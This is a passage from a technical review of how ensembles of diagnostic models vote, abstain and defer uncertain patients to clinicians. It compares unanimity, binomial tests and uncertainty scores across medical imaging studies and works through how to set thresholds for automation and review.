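The proof relies on a result about opinion polls. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, use a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. To test whether Trump was really ahead, they compare only these two. If the two were tied among all Iowa Republicans, the probability of their 490 votes splitting at least this unevenly would be 0.006. Hung and Fithian proved that this test is valid for any number of candidates, even though it ignores the others and picks Trump for testing only after he has come first. The other candidates can be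 ignored because the runner-up is the hardest rival to beat, so a leader who passes against the runner-up would pass against everyone else. The test also counts splits at least this uneven in either direction, which makes up for choosing the leader after seeing the votes.

The test published by Black and colleagues is somewhat stricter than it needs to be. With k possible answers, the chance of confirming the wrong leader is at most α(1 − 1/k), so a developer can raise the level to α × k/(k − 1) and still keep that chance at or below α. With two answers and α = 5%, the level becomes 10%. The strongest possible vote from five models, 5–0, gives p = 0.0625, which fails the test as published but passes at the adjusted level.

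The test compares only the two most common answers, which has an odd effect when the models give more than two. An 8–1–1 vote passes even though an 8–2 vote fails, because the test ignores one of the dissenting votes and 8 out of 9 gives p = 0.039. Two dissenting models therefore count for less if they predict different diseases, though a clinician might not find that case any clearer.

The theorem also requires the members to be independent draws from one training procedure. A developer who trains fifty models and keeps the best ten breaks this condition. Applying the same minimum validation score to each model separately does not break it, but g(x) then refers only to models that reach that score. Five algorithms picked by hand are not a random sample, so p has no clear meaning for them.

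The guarantee also covers only the sources of variation included in the training procedure. Frohnapfel simulated data in which both outcomes were equally likely for half of the test cases, so a good set of models should have split evenly on them. A set of 10,000 decision trees, all trained on the same 8,000 cases with different settings and seeds, disagreed far less than that. A set of 200 trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample of 800 cases, came close to the even split. The small samples probably exaggerate the contrast, and neural networks vary more between seeds than trees do. But no voting rule can detect disagreement that is absent from the set, and adding more models of the same kind does not create it.

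### Adding members

Take a patient for whom 90% of the models that the procedure can produce give one answer and 10% give the other. Under unanimity with n members, the chance of an automated answer is

0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ.

That is 82% with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The table compares this with a threshold of 80% and with the test at the 5% level.

| Members | Unanimity | 80% bar | Votes needed to pass the test | Binomial test |
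|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% | cannot pass | 0% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | cannot pass | 0% |
| 6 | 53% | 89% | 6 | 53% |
| 9 | 39% | 77% | 8 | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% | 9 | 74% |
| 15 | 21% | 94% | 12 | 94% |
| 20 | 12% | 96% | 15 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99% | 33 | nearly 100% |

Adding members therefore lowers automation under unanimity, because each new member might dissent and one dissenting vote is enough to stop the answer. It eventually raises automation under the test, because more votes give more evidence about which answer is ahead, so a smaller lead is enough.

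Under the test, the share of cases automated rises unevenly with ensemble size because votes come in whole numbers. The test allows one dissenter among nine, ten or eleven members, so ensembles of ten or eleven pass less often than ensembles of nine. The number of dissenters allowed goes up at 6, 9, 12, 15, 17 and 20 members. With two possible answers, a developer who could run ten or eleven models will automate more cases by using nine.

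The drawback of the test is that it establishes only which answer is ahead, so in a large ensemble it will confirm a narrow lead. If 60% of possible models give one answer for a patient, the chance of an automated answer under the test is 5% with ten members, 13% with twenty, 24% with fifty and 46% with a hundred, where 61 votes are enough. With a fixed bar of 80%, the chance for the same patient falls from 42% with five members to 18% with ten and 5% with twenty. Adding members makes the estimate of agreement more precise, so a fixed bar eventually separates patients whose true agreement is above it from those whose agreement is below.

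Cooper and colleagues also try voting in two rounds, which they call super ensembling. Each voter is a small ensemble that takes a majority vote. Suppose a developer divides fifty models into ten groups of five and requires all ten groups to agree. The patient with 90% agreement gets an automated answer 92% of the time, compared with 35% for ten single models. The patient with 60% agreement gets one only 2% of the time. This method needs five times as many models.

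Most real patients are easier cases than these two, so automation under unanimity falls more slowly than in the table. With two models, the abstention rate is how often they disagree, which Lockfisch and colleagues found to be 0.6% for EfficientNetB2 on blood cell images. The abstention rate was 1.3% with five models and 3.1% with all fifty. If the models had made their errors independently, about 4.5% of images would have divided five models and 36% would have divided fifty. The lower observed rates allow more automation, but they also mean that the models share many of their errors.

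### The test on drug doses, tissue and brain recordings

Black and colleagues tested their rule on seven datasets, three of them medical. The Warfarin dataset covers 4,819 patients who took the anticoagulant warfarin, and the models predict whether a patient needs a low, medium or high weekly dose based on age, weight, genes and other factors. The Colon dataset contains 5,000 images of colorectal cancer tissue in eight classes. The Seizure dataset contains brain recordings from 500 people, in which the models try to detect seizures.

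The researchers trained 500 networks on each table of data, varying only the starting weights, and drew 24 ensembles of each size from them. For the images, they trained 200 networks and drew ten ensembles. They then looked for patients for whom two ensembles of the same size gave different answers.

Ordinary majority voting reduced these conflicts but did not remove them. When each ensemble had five members, at least two ensembles still gave different answers for 5.4% of the Warfarin patients and 2.2% of the Colon images. With twenty members, these figures fell to 3.0% and 1.0%. With the test, no ensembles gave conflicting answers in any dataset. With ten members, the system abstained for 5.0% of the Warfarin patients and 3.2% of the Colon images. With twenty, it abstained for 3.1% and 1.9%.

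The absence of conflicts is not very impressive, because abstentions never count as conflicts in this comparison. The ensembles of five also had no conflicts, but only because they abstained for every patient. Cooper and colleagues use the same convention, so the option to abstain can never lower their measure of self-consistency. When ensembles do answer, the test makes opposite answers very unlikely. If the possible models are evenly split on a patient, two independent ensembles of ten would contradict each other about twice in 10,000 tries. The more informative result is that abstention rates of a few percent were enough to avoid conflicts.

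A second theorem covers patients for whom only one of two ensembles gives an answer. If each ensemble abstains for at most a share β of patients, their outputs differ for at most a share 2(α + β), where an answer from one and an abstention from the other count as a difference. For ten-member ensembles on Warfarin, this bound is 2 × (5% + 5%), or 20%. A hospital that retrains its ensemble may therefore defer different patients than before, even if no patient's answer is reversed.

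Black and colleagues also ran the test at the 1% level. In a ten-model ensemble, only a 10–0 vote passes, so these results show how requiring unanimity would have performed on the same data. Black and colleagues count each abstention as an error when they report accuracy. Dividing that accuracy by the automation rate gives the share of automated answers that were correct, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the error rates below.

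| Dataset | Majority vote of ten, no abstention | Test at 5%, ten members | Unanimity, ten members | Test at 5%, twenty members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 31.2% wrong | 5.0% deferred, 30.5% wrong | 7.8% deferred, 29.9% wrong | 3.1% deferred, 30.9% wrong |
| Colon | 7.2% wrong | 3.2% deferred, 5.6% wrong | 5.0% deferred, 5.1% wrong | 1.9% deferred, 6.1% wrong |
| Seizure | 2.5% wrong | 2.6% deferred, 1.4% wrong | 4.5% deferred, 1.0% wrong | 1.4% deferred, 1.9% wrong |

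The Warfarin row shows that consistent ensembles can still be inaccurate. The ensembles never contradicted each other, but about three in ten of their answers were wrong. No hospital could automate doses at that error rate, whichever agreement rule it used. Abstention helped more on the other two datasets, and the error rate for Seizure fell by almost half.

In all three datasets, doubling the ensemble from ten models to twenty reduced abstentions and raised the error rate among answered cases. The extra models helped the system identify the most common answer in doubtful cases, but that answer was often wrong.

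With ten members, the difference between the test and unanimity comes almost entirely from cases with a single dissenter. For Warfarin, these were 2.8% of patients, and the majority was right in only about half of them. For Colon, it was right in about two thirds. Even one dissenter was therefore a sign of a hard case, and the majority was right much less often than its 90% share of the vote might suggest.

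The test can also send far more cases to experts than it did on these datasets. German Credit has only 1,000 loan records, and many hospital datasets are no larger. On it, ensembles of ten models abstained in 29% of cases and ensembles of twenty in 17%.

### Unanimity on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues drew ensembles from their fifty models for each kind of image and required all members to agree. For ensembles of two and five, they report these results for their most and least consistent examples:

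| | Single model | Two members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt: automation rate | 100% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt: agreement with another ensemble of the same size | 99.6% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Breast ultrasound, ResNet50: automation rate | 100% | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| Breast ultrasound, ResNet50: agreement with another ensemble of the same size | 88.5% | 98.4% | 100% |

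Ensembles of two models removed most of the conflicts and ensembles of five removed practically all of them, as expected from a simple calculation. If the possible models are evenly split on a patient, the probability that two ensembles of size n both give an answer and the answers conflict is 2/4ⁿ. This is 50% for single models, 12.5% for ensembles of two and 0.2% for ensembles of five. There is little reason to use more than five models if consistency is the only goal.

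Requiring agreement also improved accuracy. Single ResNet50 models got an average of 83.9% of the breast ultrasound images right. In a separate set of random draws, pairs of models agreed on 89.1% of images and were right on 88.1% of those, while groups of six agreed on 75.3% and were right on 92.4% of those. On the 156 test images, a single model would make about 25 errors. A pair would make about 17 and defer 17 images, and a group of six would make about 9 and defer 39. Going from two models to six therefore prevents about one error for every three additional images that a clinician has to read.

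For every dataset and architecture, ensembles of two to fifteen models were more accurate on the images they answered than the best of the fifty single models was on all images. This comparison favours the ensembles, because the single model also had to answer the hard cases. A fairer comparison would let the single model skip its least certain cases too.

Lockfisch and colleagues also tested looser rules that required 90% or 80% of the votes. Under these rules, abstentions stopped rising as the ensemble grew, and sometimes fell, but stricter thresholds always gave more accurate answers. On breast ultrasound, the answers that met the 80% threshold were no more accurate than those of the best single model, and sometimes less, even though that model answered every case. In ensembles with fewer than ten members, a 90% threshold is the same as unanimity.

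### When two ensembles can be compared

The agreement figures above leave out patients for whom either ensemble abstained, because an abstention gives no diagnosis to compare. Lockfisch and colleagues point out that this can make the results look too good. If an ensemble abstains on every difficult patient, agreement is measured only on easy ones.

Their results for ensembles of ten models are less favorable. On abdominal CT with ResNet50, stability rose from 95.89% for single models to 97.54% for the ensembles. On breast ultrasound, it fell from 89.99% to 87.85% with ResNet50 and from 89.40% to 86.97% with EfficientNetB2.

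The fall must come from patients whom one ensemble answered and the other deferred, because opposite answers are too rare to explain it. Even if each model were equally likely to give either answer for a patient, two ensembles of ten would reach opposite unanimous answers only about twice in a million tries. Agreement can be measured only where both ensembles answer, so patients deferred by one cannot count as stable, which makes the figures conservative. The figures still show that, on hard images, which patients reach a clinician depends on which ten models the developer happened to train. Under unanimity, one unusual model is enough to change who is deferred.

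### Which rule for how many models

With two to five models, requiring unanimity is the practical choice. The test cannot pass at the usual significance level with so few votes, and a fixed majority is unreliable. If the possible models are split 60–40 on a patient, at least four out of five would still agree 42% of the time. Requiring even two models to agree removed most of the conflicts on breast ultrasound.

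With two possible answers and six to eight models, the test is the same as requiring all the models to agree. Of these sizes, six automates the most cases, and if the hospital trained the models independently, it also gets Black and colleagues' guarantee without giving up anything more.

With nine to about twenty models, the test suits a hospital that mainly wants to keep answers from depending on chance in training and can defer only a few cases. Lockfisch and colleagues chose unanimity for its simplicity but think the test may be better suited to actual use. If the hospital is more worried about wrong answers, the results for cases where a single model disagreed support unanimity. In the medical datasets of Black and colleagues, unanimity deferred between 1.8 and 2.8 percentage points more cases than the test, and the majority was wrong about many of these extra cases.

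With fifty models or more, unanimity and the test are both hard to defend. Under unanimity, a single badly trained model can block an answer, while the test accepts a 33–17 vote. If vote shares matched the frequency of disease, about a third of the answers at that split would be wrong. A fixed majority makes more sense because the developer can measure how often answers at each vote share are wrong and set the required majority accordingly, though this rule still ignores the confidence of each model's prediction.

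## Using the models' probabilities instead of counting votes

A vote records only which side of the cut-off a model's probability falls on. With a cut-off of 50%, a model that gives a patient a 51% probability of disease casts the same vote as a model that gives 99%. Suppose five models give one patient probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95%, 45% and 45%, and another patient 55%, 55%, 55%, 5% and 5%. Both patients get three votes for disease and two against, so a majority vote predicts disease for both. But the average probability is 75% for the first patient and 35% for the second, so averaging predicts disease only for the first.

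A system that uses the models' probabilities usually averages them to get its answer and abstains when a separate uncertainty score is too high. The developer has to choose that score, and some common choices are only weakly related to the risk of a wrong answer.

### Four scores for one patient

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, write p_m for the probability of disease that member m gives, M for the number of members, and p̄ for the average of their probabilities. The main scores are:

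- Confidence, max(p̄, 1 − p̄), which is the average probability of the answer the system would give. It runs from 0.5 to 1.
- Entropy, H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄), which is 0 when the average is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50%.
- Variance, (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)², which measures how far the members' probabilities spread around their average.
- Mutual information, H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m), which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members.

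With two possible answers, ranking patients by confidence or by entropy gives the same order, because entropy always falls as confidence rises. With three or more, the order can differ. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same confidence as 50%, 25% and 25%, but a lower entropy.

Variance and mutual information are disagreement scores. Rearranging the last formula splits the entropy of the average into the members' individual uncertainty and the uncertainty due to disagreement between them. Mutual information is only the second part. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) explains that it is large only when members are individually confident but inconsistent with each other.

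Three invented patients show the difference:

| Members' probabilities | Votes | Confidence | Entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 5–0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient B: 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.25 | 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.085 | 0.20 |
| Patient C: 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 5–0 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.024 | 0.12 |

For patient B, the members' entropies are 0.20, 0.33, 0.67, 0.61 and 0.56, which average 0.47. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the mean prediction, 0.67, gives a mutual information of 0.20.

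Patient A has the best possible disagreement score, so a system that abstained only on disagreement would always answer, even though 40% of such answers would be wrong if the probabilities were well calibrated. For patients like C, only about 9% of answers would be wrong, yet a disagreement score would send C to a clinician before A. Ranking by confidence would send A first, but it cannot distinguish A from B. Another test may help with A, because all the models are uncertain given the available information, while more training data might reduce the models' disagreement about B.

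Using confidence or entropy also means assuming that doubt is greatest at 50%, which is true only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The hospital that considers a missed ovarian cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral refers patients from 10% upwards. If an unnecessary referral counts as 1 unit of harm, referring a patient with a 60% probability of cancer has an expected harm of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and sending home a patient with a 9% probability has an expected harm of 0.09 × 9 = 0.81. The second decision is riskier, although its confidence is 91%, compared with 60% for the first. Such a hospital should rank patients by the expected harm of the system's answer.

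### Whether disagreement finds the errors

To compare scores, researchers rank the test patients from least to most doubtful and calculate the error rate among the first patient, the first two, the first three and so on. The risk–coverage curve plots these error rates against the share of patients the system answers. The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average of these error rates, so lower is better. If a system gets two of ten patients wrong and ranks those two as the most doubtful, its AURC is 0.03. If it ranks them as the least doubtful, its AURC is 0.49.

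*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) reports an AURC of 0.045 for mutual information, 0.036 for variance and 0.031 for the confidence of the averaged prediction.

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, used simulated cases to study why disagreement ranks errors badly. Each case had a difficulty shared by all members of the ensemble, and each member added its own noise. In 40% of cases, the standard deviation of that noise was up to six times as large as in the rest. Reviewers could check one case in ten. Across 40 combinations of ensemble size and noise, the share of the ensemble's errors that reviewers saw was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when cases were ranked by mutual information than when they were ranked by entropy.

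Mutual information did worse because it leaves out the doubt that members share. Adding members widened the gap, from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty when the difference in noise was largest. Averaging many members cancels their individual noise, so the remaining errors come mostly from the shared difficulty, on which the members agree.

Disagreement can still add information beyond confidence, but it added little in this simulation. A score that combined the two using the simulation's known parameters found at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy did. Bernardino and Aparicio also proved that the extra information disagreement gives about errors shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The proof covers ensembles that average log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), while the simulation averaged probabilities. The two methods can give different answers. If three members predict 95%, 95% and 0.1%, averaging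 the probabilities gives 63%, but averaging the log-odds gives 42%. Both results also depend on the simulated noise being random, and real models make systematic errors too.

*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) found a similar result on real breast scans, using disagreement between predictions from different images of the same patient rather than from different models. When the system answered for about 80% of patients, ranking them by confidence alone led to 43 errors in 651 answers, and adding disagreement to the ranking led to 42. At about 90%, both rankings led to 67 errors in 731 answers.

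By contrast, *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) reports a benefit from using disagreement between foundation models (large pretrained networks) to classify scans of whole pathology slides. On the task with the most classes, its method reduced AURC by 36.8% compared with a plain ensemble and by 33.7% compared with the best single model. Networks with different pretraining may well disagree in more informative ways than networks that differ only in their seeds. But *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) warns that when AURC is used to compare different predictors, it depends on both accuracy and the quality of the ranking. The method may also have made better predictions, so the figures do not isolate the value of disagreement. The thyroid comparison avoids this problem because all three scores ranked the same answers.

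Disagreement is better suited to detecting unfamiliar cases. *probly* (2026), a software library with a benchmark of uncertainty methods, uses total uncertainty to rank errors on familiar data and the disagreement part to detect unfamiliar data. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, the mutual information of an ordinary four-member ensemble, a measure of its disagreement, was 3.2 times as high on photographs from another collection as on photographs from its training collection. A hospital could therefore use disagreement to flag unusual scans while ranking ordinary patients by confidence.

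### Training a network to decide when to abstain

Instead of choosing a score, a developer can train a second model to predict when the ensemble is wrong. Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, did this for medical images. Their method works in four steps:

1. Train three or five networks and take a weighted average of their probabilities.
2. For each image in a separate validation set, calculate two numbers from the average and record whether the ensemble's answer was wrong.
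3. Train a small neural network, the gate, to estimate the probability of an error from the two numbers.
4. For a new patient, abstain if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

The tests covered twelve public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images, with tasks such as detecting COVID-19, tuberculosis, bleeding in the brain and cancer. The reported average reduction in AURC is 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. That baseline ranked cases by the highest averaged probability after temperature scaling, which corrects overconfident or underconfident models by dividing their raw outputs by a constant. The comparison is fair because the baseline uses the score that did best in the thyroid study.

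Hong and colleagues give AURC values for six of the twelve datasets:

| Dataset | Three members: baseline | Three members: DEGRE | Five members: baseline | Five members: DEGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex (X-ray) | 0.0028 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| SARS-CoV-2 (CT) | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 0.0058 | 0.0020 |
| Intracranial hemorrhage (CT) | 0.0087 | 0.0031 | 0.0221 | 0.0043 |
| Head CT hemorrhage | 0.0450 | 0.0182 | 0.0334 | 0.0089 |
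| Brain tumor (MRI) | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Brain cancer (MRI) | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

On these six, the reduction averages 55% with three members and 52% with five. Some of the largest gains rest on little evidence. The percentages for the head CT dataset are consistent with a test set of only 30 scans. If the test set was that size, the five-member baseline deferred five scans and got two of the other 25 wrong, while DEGRE deferred two and got two of the other 28 wrong. On intracranial hemorrhage, the baseline got much worse when it went from three members to five, so the claim that DEGRE with three members is seven times better than the baseline with five exaggerates DEGRE's advantage. With three members each, DEGRE is 2.8 times better.

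The explanation for the gains is also doubtful. The abstract describes the gate's two inputs as consensus confidence and variance between members. But the formula for the second input is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not measure disagreement, so patients A and B would get identical inputs. With two possible answers, such as bleeding or no bleeding, entropy adds no information beyond confidence. If the gate always estimated a lower risk of error for more confident answers, it would rank cases the same way as confidence alone. Any gain on such a task must come from a gate that sometimes ranks a less confident answer as safer, or from a difference in how the two systems combine their members.

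In a separate test that used a fixed formula instead of a trained gate, adding what Hong and colleagues call disagreement improved AURC on head CT from 0.0334 to 0.0282 but worsened it on SARS-CoV-2 from 0.0058 to 0.0081. DEGRE is therefore evidence that a trained gate can beat a confidence threshold on some small benchmarks, but not that disagreement is the reason. A gate also needs errors to learn from, and an ensemble that is right 97% of the time makes only about six on 200 validation images.

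### Pap smears: one model against the average of two

In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) asked whether averaging networks makes confidence a better score. They trained two small networks of different designs, Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M, to classify 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal. They compared the better network with the average of both.

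| | Better single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells classified as normal | 10 | 14 |
| AURC, mean of five test sets | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Share of images answered before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |

Averaging halved AURC and lowered it in all five test sets, probably because the second network assigns lower confidence to some of the first network's confident mistakes, which moves them down the ranking. Averaging also pulls correct probabilities towards the middle, which would explain the worse calibration.

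The jump from 18.3% to 72.8% is less reliable than the AURC result, because one confident error ends an error-free run. The single network's run ended after about 168 images. Averaging also missed four more abnormal cells. Missing an abnormal cell is the more serious error in screening, but AURC gives it the same weight as a false alarm.

### Adding a test of stability

A prediction can be confident and still change when the input changes slightly. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine both concerns in one score. They create slightly altered copies of each case, run every member on all of them, and calculate

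c = |p̄ − ½| − (average change in a member's probability between the case and its copies).

The system defers the case if c falls below a threshold. The first term, the ensemble margin, is the confidence minus one half, so patients A and B both have a margin of 0.10. If small alterations moved the members' probabilities by 0.03 on average for each patient, c would be 0.07 for both. The formula does not directly include disagreement between members.

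Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on text and on tables of income and banking data, not on patients. For one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, they trained 100 models with error rates within three percentage points of the best. At a fixed threshold, a single model let through about 40% of its errors, an ensemble of three about 25%, and all 100 together about 15%. Adding models beyond about ten made little difference.

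This does not prove that a single model is worse for the same amount of expert work, because at that threshold larger ensembles also deferred more correct answers, and a single model with a stricter threshold might have caught more errors. The second finding is more useful here. A score calculated from five models was better than a score from one at predicting which cases the 100 models would disagree on, and using ten models was only slightly better than using five.

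### Combining votes with a probability cut-off

Votes and probabilities can also work together. Christodoulou, Christofi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Classification of Mild Cognitive Impairment and Cognitively Normal Patients*, trained three models built from decision trees on sex, age, diastolic blood pressure and two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease. The system answered only if at least two of the three models agreed and their average probability exceeded a cut-off. These are the results for 592 test records:

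| Probability cut-off | Deferred | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 8.4% | 24.7% |
| 0.80 | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| 0.90 | 43.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.1% | 15.7% |

The best single model was wrong on 27.2% of all records. The abstract reports that the system flagged 23.3% of cases as uncertain and had an accuracy of 83.2%, but the system deferred 43.6% of cases at that accuracy.

If the probabilities were well calibrated, at most 10% of the answers above the 0.90 cut-off would be wrong, and at most 5% of those above 0.95. The actual error rates were 16.8% and 15.7%, so the models were overconfident, and the developer should have recalibrated them before choosing a cut-off. The true error rates may be even higher, because each record is a visit rather than a person, and Christodoulou and colleagues describe no step to prevent the same person's visits from appearing in both the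 training and the test data. They also report that 90.5% of cases were correct or withheld, but almost half of those were withheld, so those patients still needed a diagnosis.

### When the answer is a number

Some models predict a quantity instead of a class. *Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT* (Wesp, Schachtner and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble of 20 networks that estimated the age of people between 15 and 30 from CT scans of the collarbone. Each network gave only an age, without a probability that could serve as a measure of confidence, so the study used the standard deviation of the 20 estimates instead.

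On 300 test scans, the average error was 1.65 years. Deferring the 20% of scans with the most disagreement reduced it to 1.57 years, and deferring half reduced it to 1.35. Deferring half also reduced the worst error from 7.3 years to 5.3. Disagreement was therefore somewhat useful for identifying errors, but some large errors remained among the scans that were not deferred.

Wesp and colleagues estimated that an ideal reader using a standard reference method would be wrong by at most 3.8 years on these scans. The ensemble had to defer more than 82.9% of the scans to keep its largest error below that limit. Its worst estimate was for a man whose collarbone showed bone loss, probably from cancer. An error of several years can lead an authority to treat a child as an adult, so the average error is a poor guide to whether such a system is safe.

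### What one model can do and what takes several

A single model with a confidence threshold can catch errors almost as well as an ensemble. In the thyroid study, single models reached an average AURC of 0.032, against 0.031 for the ensemble of five. Those five models differed only in their seeds. Averaging helped much more in the Pap smear study, where the two networks had different designs. Two studies can't settle when an ensemble is worth using, but a hospital that has a well-trained model and patients like those in its training data should test a confidence threshold on that model before running five. If it does use an ensemble, a disagreement measure is worth using only if it catches errors better than the averaged confidence does.

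A strict threshold on one model cannot reveal whether an answer depends on the choice of model, so a hospital has to compare several. If it installed only the model that gives patient B a probability of 95%, the positive answer would pass a 90% threshold.

A high enough threshold on the average probability blocks every answer that any member contradicts. If even one of M members gives the chosen answer a probability below 50%, the average stays below 1 − 1/(2M), whatever the others predict. That limit is 75% for two members, 90% for five and 95% for ten. A hospital that uses a five-member ensemble and answers only when the average is at least 90% therefore ensures unanimity without counting votes. It also defers patients like A, whom a unanimity rule would let through. With a lower threshold, it would need a separate limit on disagreement to block answers that some members contradict.

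## Setting the thresholds for automation and review

After choosing a score, a hospital has to decide how doubtful a case may be before a clinician takes over. A stricter threshold gives fewer wrong answers and more cases to review. Both numbers depend on the system and the patients, so the developer has to measure them on patients with confirmed diagnoses.

### Separate data for each step

The developer divides these patients into four groups, with nobody in more than one:

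1. **Training.** The members learn from these patients.
2. **Calibration.** The developer uses these patients to correct the members' probabilities.
3. **Threshold choice.** The developer tries out thresholds on these patients and picks one.
4. **Testing.** The developer measures the finished system on these patients once and changes nothing afterwards.

Models are often overconfident about the patients they were trained on, so a threshold that looks safe on the training group is usually too loose. The third and fourth groups must be separate because the threshold that performs best out of many does so partly by chance. If a developer tries 50 thresholds, one may look good only because few difficult patients happened to be among the cases it would automate.

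### Starting from the error rate or from the workload

A hospital can choose its error rate or its review load, but not both. It can fix a tolerated error rate, take the loosest threshold that stays within it, and read the review load off the risk–coverage curve, or it can fix the number of cases its clinicians can review and read off the error rate.

The study of mild cognitive impairment in the previous section shows how a clinic could set the threshold from either its review capacity or the error rate it tolerates. A clinic able to review a quarter of the records would use the cut-off of 0.80 and accept that 21.2% of the automated answers are wrong. One that tolerates at most 17% wrong automated answers would need the cut-off of 0.90 and have to review 43.6% of the records. If neither option is acceptable, the clinic needs a better model.

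### Thresholds from the costs of errors

The risk–coverage curve treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Chow's cost rule, which goes back to his work on character recognition, can give each error its own cost and choose the cheapest decision for each patient. Write C_R for the cost of a review, and C_FN and C_FP for the costs of a false negative and a false positive, as before. For a patient with probability p of disease, the expected costs are:

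- p × C_FN for an automated "no"
- (1 − p) × C_FP for an automated "yes"
- C_R for a review

A "no" has a lower expected loss than a review if p < C_R / C_FN, and a "yes" has a lower expected loss than a review if p > 1 − C_R / C_FP. Between these two values, review has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. The system should then output "no" when the probability of disease is below 1/100, or 1%, and "yes" when it is above 1 − 1/5, or 80%. For a patient with a probability of 30%, a "no" has an expected loss of 30 and a "yes" 3.5, so a review is the best choice. At 90%, a "yes" has an expected loss of 0.5, so it is better than a review.

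The rule also shows when review isn't worthwhile. Without review, the best single cut-off would be 5 / (100 + 5), or 4.8%. A patient at that cut-off has an expected loss of 4.8 whichever answer the system gives, and no patient has a higher one if the system applies the cut-off. If the loss assigned to a review is more than 4.8, the system should therefore never defer anyone.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated near the thresholds and that the reviewer is always right. Calibration is hard to check there because it takes many patients to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%. If clinicians missed a tenth of the diseased patients they reviewed, the threshold for an automated "yes" would fall from 80% to 27%.

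### A worked case: thyroid nodules

Sadib and colleagues set their thresholds from target error rates instead of costs. Their system uses ultrasound images of thyroid nodules to suggest whether a patient needs a fine-needle biopsy. The dataset has 5,000 images, of which 3,574 show malignant nodules.

They ran the whole procedure five times, each time with a different 1,000 images as the test group. They split the other 4,000 into 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for calibration and 400 for choosing thresholds. The ensemble had five members with the same architecture and different random seeds. Each image then went through these steps:

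1. If the mutual information between the members exceeded a limit, a radiologist reviewed the image. The limit was the value that let 80% of the threshold images through.
2. If the average probability of malignancy was below a lower threshold, the system suggested no biopsy.
3. If it was at or above an upper threshold, the system recommended a biopsy.
4. Images between the two thresholds also went to a radiologist.

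The lower threshold was the highest value at which at least 98% of the "no biopsy" suggestions in the threshold group were correct, so the target was an NPV of 98%. The upper threshold was the lowest value that gave a PPV of at least 95%. Over all five test groups, the results were:

| | Malignant | Benign | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 14 | 429 | 443 (8.86%) |
| Biopsy recommended | 2,852 | 148 | 3,000 (60.00%) |
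| Radiologist review | 708 | 849 | 1,557 (31.14%) |

The PPV was 2,852 / 3,000, or 95.1%, which met the target. The NPV was 429 / 443, or 96.8%, below the target of 98%. Sadib and colleagues report an NPV of 97.79%, the average of the five test groups, which also misses the target. The pooled figure of 96.8% is lower because the groups with more "no biopsy" suggestions also had a larger share of wrong ones. With 14 errors in 443 "no biopsy" suggestions, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

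The abstract reports the same 14 errors as 0.39% of the malignant images, which sounds safer than an NPV of 96.8%. Both figures are correct, but the first is the chance that the system wrongly rules out a cancer, and the second is the chance that a patient given a "no biopsy" suggestion has no cancer. On its own, the system suggested no biopsy for only 30% of the benign images, and it sent 60% of them to a radiologist.

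When Sadib and colleagues replaced mutual information with the confidence of the averaged prediction as the gate and chose the thresholds again, the average NPV rose to 98.9%. The share of malignant images wrongly ruled out fell to 0.14%, while the review rate rose by only about one percentage point. Single models with the same confidence gate reached an NPV of 97.9%, so averaging five models helped with the rare "no" answers, although it had barely improved the overall ranking of errors.

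The dataset doesn't identify patients, so images of one person may have appeared in both the training and the test groups. That would make all these results look better than they should.

### Why small threshold groups mislead

The five repetitions used the same method on the same dataset, yet the thresholds came out very different. The ranges in brackets show how far each threshold moved when Sadib and colleagues resampled the 400 threshold images:

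| Repetition | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% (3.8–29.4%) | 91.8% (83.5–97.4%) |
| 2 | 1.0% (0.9–26.6%) | 75.7% (51.7–88.6%) |
| 3 | 37.8% (15.4–48.6%) | 72.8% (51.6–91.0%) |
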